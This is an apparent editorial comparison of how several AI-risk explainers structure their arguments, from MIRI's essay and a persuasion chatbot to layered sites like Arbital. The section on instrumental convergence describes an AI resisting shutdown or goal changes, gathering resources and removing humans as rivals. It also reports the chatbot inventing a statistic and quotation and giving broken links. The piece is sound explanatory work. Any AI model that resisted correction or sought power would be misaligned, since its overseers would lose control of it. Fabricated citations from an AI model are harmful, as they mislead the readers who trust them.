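AISafety.info keeps each page short and relies on readers to open the next one. Other projects divide the same material differently. At AISafety.dance, the game designer Nicky Case puts extra detail inside a long illustrated series, *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*. In February 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *The Problem*, a single essay that takes 32 minutes to read, along with a separate summary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's public work, wrote a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and put the remaining questions on a free website. A small non-profit, the AI Safety and Governance Fund, has a chatbot that responds to objections readers type in.

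Two older sites instead wrote the same page at several levels of difficulty. Arbital did this for mathematics and AI alignment, and Skeptical Science does it for climate change.

| Explainer | What the reader sees first | Where the detail sits | Who chooses the depth | How the text stays current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info | Two headlines, then links | Separate answers | The reader | Editors revise answers, and readers can suggest changes |
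| AISafety.dance | An illustrated overview of three parts | Boxes that open inside the text | The reader | Case adds dated updates, some of them inside the boxes |
| MIRI's essay | Five key points | Further down the page | Mostly the writers | No dated updates in the text |
| The book's website | A short note for each chapter | Answers to common questions | The reader | Readers can submit new questions |
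| The fund's chatbot | A box for questions | In the chatbot's replies | The chatbot, going by the question | The fund changes the chatbot's instructions |
| Arbital | One version of a page | Other versions of the same page | The reader, sometimes with guidance | Development stopped in 2017 |
| Skeptical Science | A myth and a short reply | Intermediate and advanced versions | The reader | Volunteers revise the replies |

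### Writing the same page more than once

Yudkowsky and a few programmers started Arbital in the mid-2010s. A page there could have several versions, such as one for readers comfortable with algebra and one for readers who weren't. Its best-known guide, on Bayes' rule in probability, first asked readers what they wanted to learn, then led them through a matching series of pages. This helps with a problem that AISafety.info leaves to its visitors, because newcomers can usually say whether they know algebra but can't tell which technical terms they will misread.

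The drawback is that three versions of a page take roughly three times the work, and an editor who corrects one has to check the other two. Arbital never attracted enough writers. Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment pages himself, and most of them seem to exist in only one version.

Skeptical Science has done this for much longer. John Cook, then a web developer in Australia, started it in 2007, and volunteers now maintain replies to more than 200 claims against climate science. Someone who looks up "It's the sun" first sees the claim and a short reply, then a basic explanation with tabs for intermediate and advanced ones. All the versions reach the same conclusion, so a reader who stops at the basic one misses only some of the evidence.

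That works because climate scientists agree on the main point. In 2013 Cook and colleagues found that about 97% of the research abstracts that took a position on the cause of recent warming attributed it to humans. AI researchers have no similar consensus on extinction risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People who are worried about extinction also disagree about how likely it is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance above 90% unless governments step in soon. MIRI also quotes Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent AI, as saying it was between 10% and 90%.

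A "basic" answer about the size of the risk therefore has to omit some experts' views, not just shorten them. AISafety.info's policy of representing all the major positions among AI safety researchers partly answers this objection. The policy can work in an article of several paragraphs, which has room for three positions, but not in a headline. It also covers only disagreements among safety researchers, so the editors don't have to represent a computer scientist who thinks the whole field is mistaken.

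The objection applies more to some questions than others, though. The climate format suits misunderstandings of the argument, such as the belief that AI would have to become conscious before it could be dangerous, because people on both sides of the debate could agree on a short correction. But an honest basic answer about whether we could keep control of a superintelligent system would have to say that researchers disagree and give the main reason on each side.

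### Detail that opens inside the text

Case calls the expandable passages on AISafety.dance "Nutshells". A phrase with a dotted underline opens a passage within the text, while a solid underline marks an ordinary link to another page. One Nutshell can contain another, and other websites can embed them. Readers can follow a tangent without losing their place, much as they could on AISafety.info's old expanding page, but on AISafety.dance they return to a continuous text instead of a list of expanded questions.

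Case also includes optional flashcards that test readers on what they have just read and repeat the questions at growing intervals. None of the other explainers here makes it as easy for readers to notice when they haven't understood something.

The series also shows how folding can go wrong when facts change. In May 2024 Case wrote that image generators couldn't reliably draw more than a few objects. A Nutshell held the evidence, which was four attempts by each of three image generators to draw a yellow pyramid between a red sphere and a green cylinder, all on top of a blue cube. In December 2025 Case added an update to the same Nutshell, saying the claim was now false and that ChatGPT 5.1 had drawn the scene correctly on its first try. But the visible sentence still makes the old claim, with its 2024 date, so only readers who open the Nutshell see the correction.

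Case had planned to switch to a harder test, drawing a chessboard in its starting position. Image generators were still failing it in July 2025, but by December they seemed to have learned it too. Case also rewrote the opening of the series, which used to contrast AI's skill at imitating artists with its trouble drawing several objects. The new version asks why AI can solve Olympiad-level maths problems but can't play Pokémon. The Pokémon claim was already doubtful, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, with a lot of help from purpose-built software. Examples of what AI can't do are vivid and easy to understand, but they need checking every few months, and any correction has to appear in the same place as the claim.

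Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses collapsible sections for recaps. The reader who recommended such sections to AISafety.info pointed out that Karnofsky often recaps earlier essays so that people who haven't read them can follow the new one. A folded recap takes up only one line, and new readers can open it to find the premise they're missing. AISafety.info's article on AI and goals could use one at the phrase "as argued previously". BlueDot's Future of AI course, a short online introduction for the general public, also uses collapsible sections. Course designers, unlike website writers, know which lesson came before, so they can fold material the student has already seen.

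### A book with its details on the web

In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares puts the book's length at about 60,000 words. The forum user yams (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a call for translators named after the book, expected the website to have between 150,000 and 300,000 words, or two and a half to five times the length of the book. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers not to read the website from end to end. They say the book covers the entire core argument and the website is for people with a particular question or objection.

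This division is sensible for someone who has read the book, but someone who arrives from a search engine gets the layers in the wrong order. *Resources for Chapter 5* begins with a list of topics it doesn't cover because they are in the book. The first is "What motive would AI have for wiping us out?", and the next ones include whether a very intelligent AI would discover that it should help us, and whether it would keep humans around to trade with. These are some of the first questions a sceptic would ask. The free pages go on to address many other hopes about why superintelligence might turn out well, but readers have to buy the book to get the basic answer.

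*Resources for Chapter 3* does better on one point. It explains at the top that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers events towards certain outcomes, whether or not it has feelings, so a reader without the book can at least follow the vocabulary. The reader again needs the book to learn how a machine could come to want anything in this sense.

Moving so much material out of the book also had a drawback for its readers. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with "premises that aren't fully explained". Some of the missing explanations may be on the website, but an unconvinced reader has little reason to look there.

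### A chatbot that starts from the reader's objection

Mikhail Samin runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund. In conversations with strangers, from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, Samin listens for what the other person is missing and explains only that. The fund's chatbot is an attempt to automate this. It asks for the user's age and profession to adapt its explanations, and it works from about 290,000 tokens of background material, the length of two or three ordinary books. It writes a new argument for each person, whereas AISafety.info's chatbot looks for an existing answer and links to sources.

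The fund says on its website that users moved "nearly halfway" towards having their minds completely changed. The figure comes from a rating that the chatbot requests after a reply. Users answer "How helpful was this?" on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). Samin (2025) reported 24 ratings, with an average of 4.46 and a median of 5, in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*.

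These numbers don't measure a change of opinion. The question is about helpfulness, and only the label at the top of the scale mentions changing one's mind. Someone who found the reply useful but still disagreed might choose 5, and someone who was already convinced might choose 0, as at least one person did. The fund didn't ask what people believed beforehand, and it had no comparison group. Samin was mainly concerned that people who leave a rating may not be typical users, and reported that visitors who came through advertisements gave a higher average and the same median. A later page, AIGSI × AISGF, reports ad visitors separately but repeats the "nearly halfway" claim.

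Better measurements exist. In three persuasion experiments, Britain's AI Security Institute had people talk to one of 19 language models that tried to win them over to a position. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared the results with a control group. A commenter on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* suggested a simpler method, asking people before and after to list the three most likely causes of human extinction. In the commenter's own research on opinion pieces and videos, typically 30% to 65% of people added AI to the list or moved it up. This method would detect a change of opinion, but not whether people had understood the argument.

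The trade-off between length and completeness also affected the chatbot. One commenter, a professional designer, asked it a short question and got a wall of text. The designer suggested a short reply with a "read more" option, which would also let the fund count how many people wanted more. The team replied that it hadn't worked out how to get the chatbot to write something "short but still valid". Human editors have the same difficulty, but they can spend an afternoon on one paragraph that thousands of people will read.

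Accuracy was also a problem. On another forum, a critic called titotal reported that the chatbot had attributed a 69% figure and a quotation to a paper that contained neither, and that its links didn't work. Samin replied that the bottom of the page warns about invented links, and that most conversations are about arguments, not survey figures. That may be true, but a skeptical user who finds one fake source has good reason to distrust the rest.

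### Why would an AI seek power?

The standard answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and getting more resources. AISafety.info, AISafety.dance and MIRI all rely on it but introduce it at different points.

AISafety.info's series first makes three claims: AI systems may pursue their own goals, those goals may not match ours, and this may bring us into conflict. The third doesn't follow from the other two. People with different goals often ignore each other, and a sceptic could expect an AI to do the same. The missing step, instrumental convergence, comes later in the introductions. When the AISafety.info team asked for comments, one of its invented examples of useful feedback was that this section "doesn't add much" and could be shorter. Shortening it would be a mistake, because it explains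 why mismatched goals could lead to conflict.

Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* gives the missing step straight away, but only in a single bullet point in the overview, which says that most goals lead to the same unsafe sub-goals, such as preventing interference and gaining as much ability and as many resources as possible. Readers can see that the claim doesn't involve a lust for power. Case doesn't explain why it should hold for most goals until Part 2, which readers in 2024 had to wait three months for.

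MIRI takes longer to reach this point and then explains the mechanism. The second of the essay's five points begins with Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way but keeps trying to win. MIRI then asks the reader to imagine an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just like a wall. So is anyone who tries to switch the AI off or give it a new goal, because either would make the ball less likely to reach the top. More resources and influence would help with this goal and with almost any other.

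At that stage a reader could still reply that none of this matters if the AI has good goals, and MIRI says so too. In its third point, MIRI explains why developers will probably fail to give the AI good goals. It doesn't explain why people would die until the fourth, where it says the AI could use up resources we need to live, remove us as possible rivals, or make the planet uninhabitable with the waste and heat from its construction projects.

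Case's bullet point is the most useful of the three for a reader with only one minute, because it briefly gives the reason. MIRI's version is the most convincing for someone willing to read longer, since they can check each step. AISafety.info could fix its summary by adding a sentence saying that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch you off.

### What a single essay does better

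MIRI knows what a reader has seen before reaching the fourth point, so it can bring back Stockfish, without introducing it again, to explain that it doesn't capture pieces out of hatred. MIRI says early on that an AI can behave as if it has goals without having human feelings, which lowers the risk of confusion when it later writes that an AI will "want" something. It can also answer an objection when the reader is likely to think of it. Right after explaining why an AI might wipe us out, MIRI answers the argument that the AI would do better to trade with us by pointing out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

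AISafety.info's editors can't count on any of this, because any article may be the first one a visitor opens. This makes a long argument much harder to present, but hardly matters for a question like "What is compute?".

An essay has a fixed order, so someone who already believes that AI will surpass humans still has to read or skip the section on that. *The Problem* also ends by calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, so anyone who shares it to explain the risk is sharing a policy demand as well. AISafety.info avoids this by not advocating particular policies.

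Errors are also harder to contain. A critic on LessWrong objected to a sentence in *The Problem* claiming that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". The critic's counterexamples included chess, which programs had played for about four decades before one beat the world champion. Someone defending the essay's broader argument agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The sentence remains on MIRI's own page, where readers don't see the exchange. The version that MIRI posted to LessWrong in August 2025 also differs slightly in wording. It calls the Go program AlphaGo Zero "vastly more capable" than any human player after three days of training, while the version on MIRI's site calls it "more capable".
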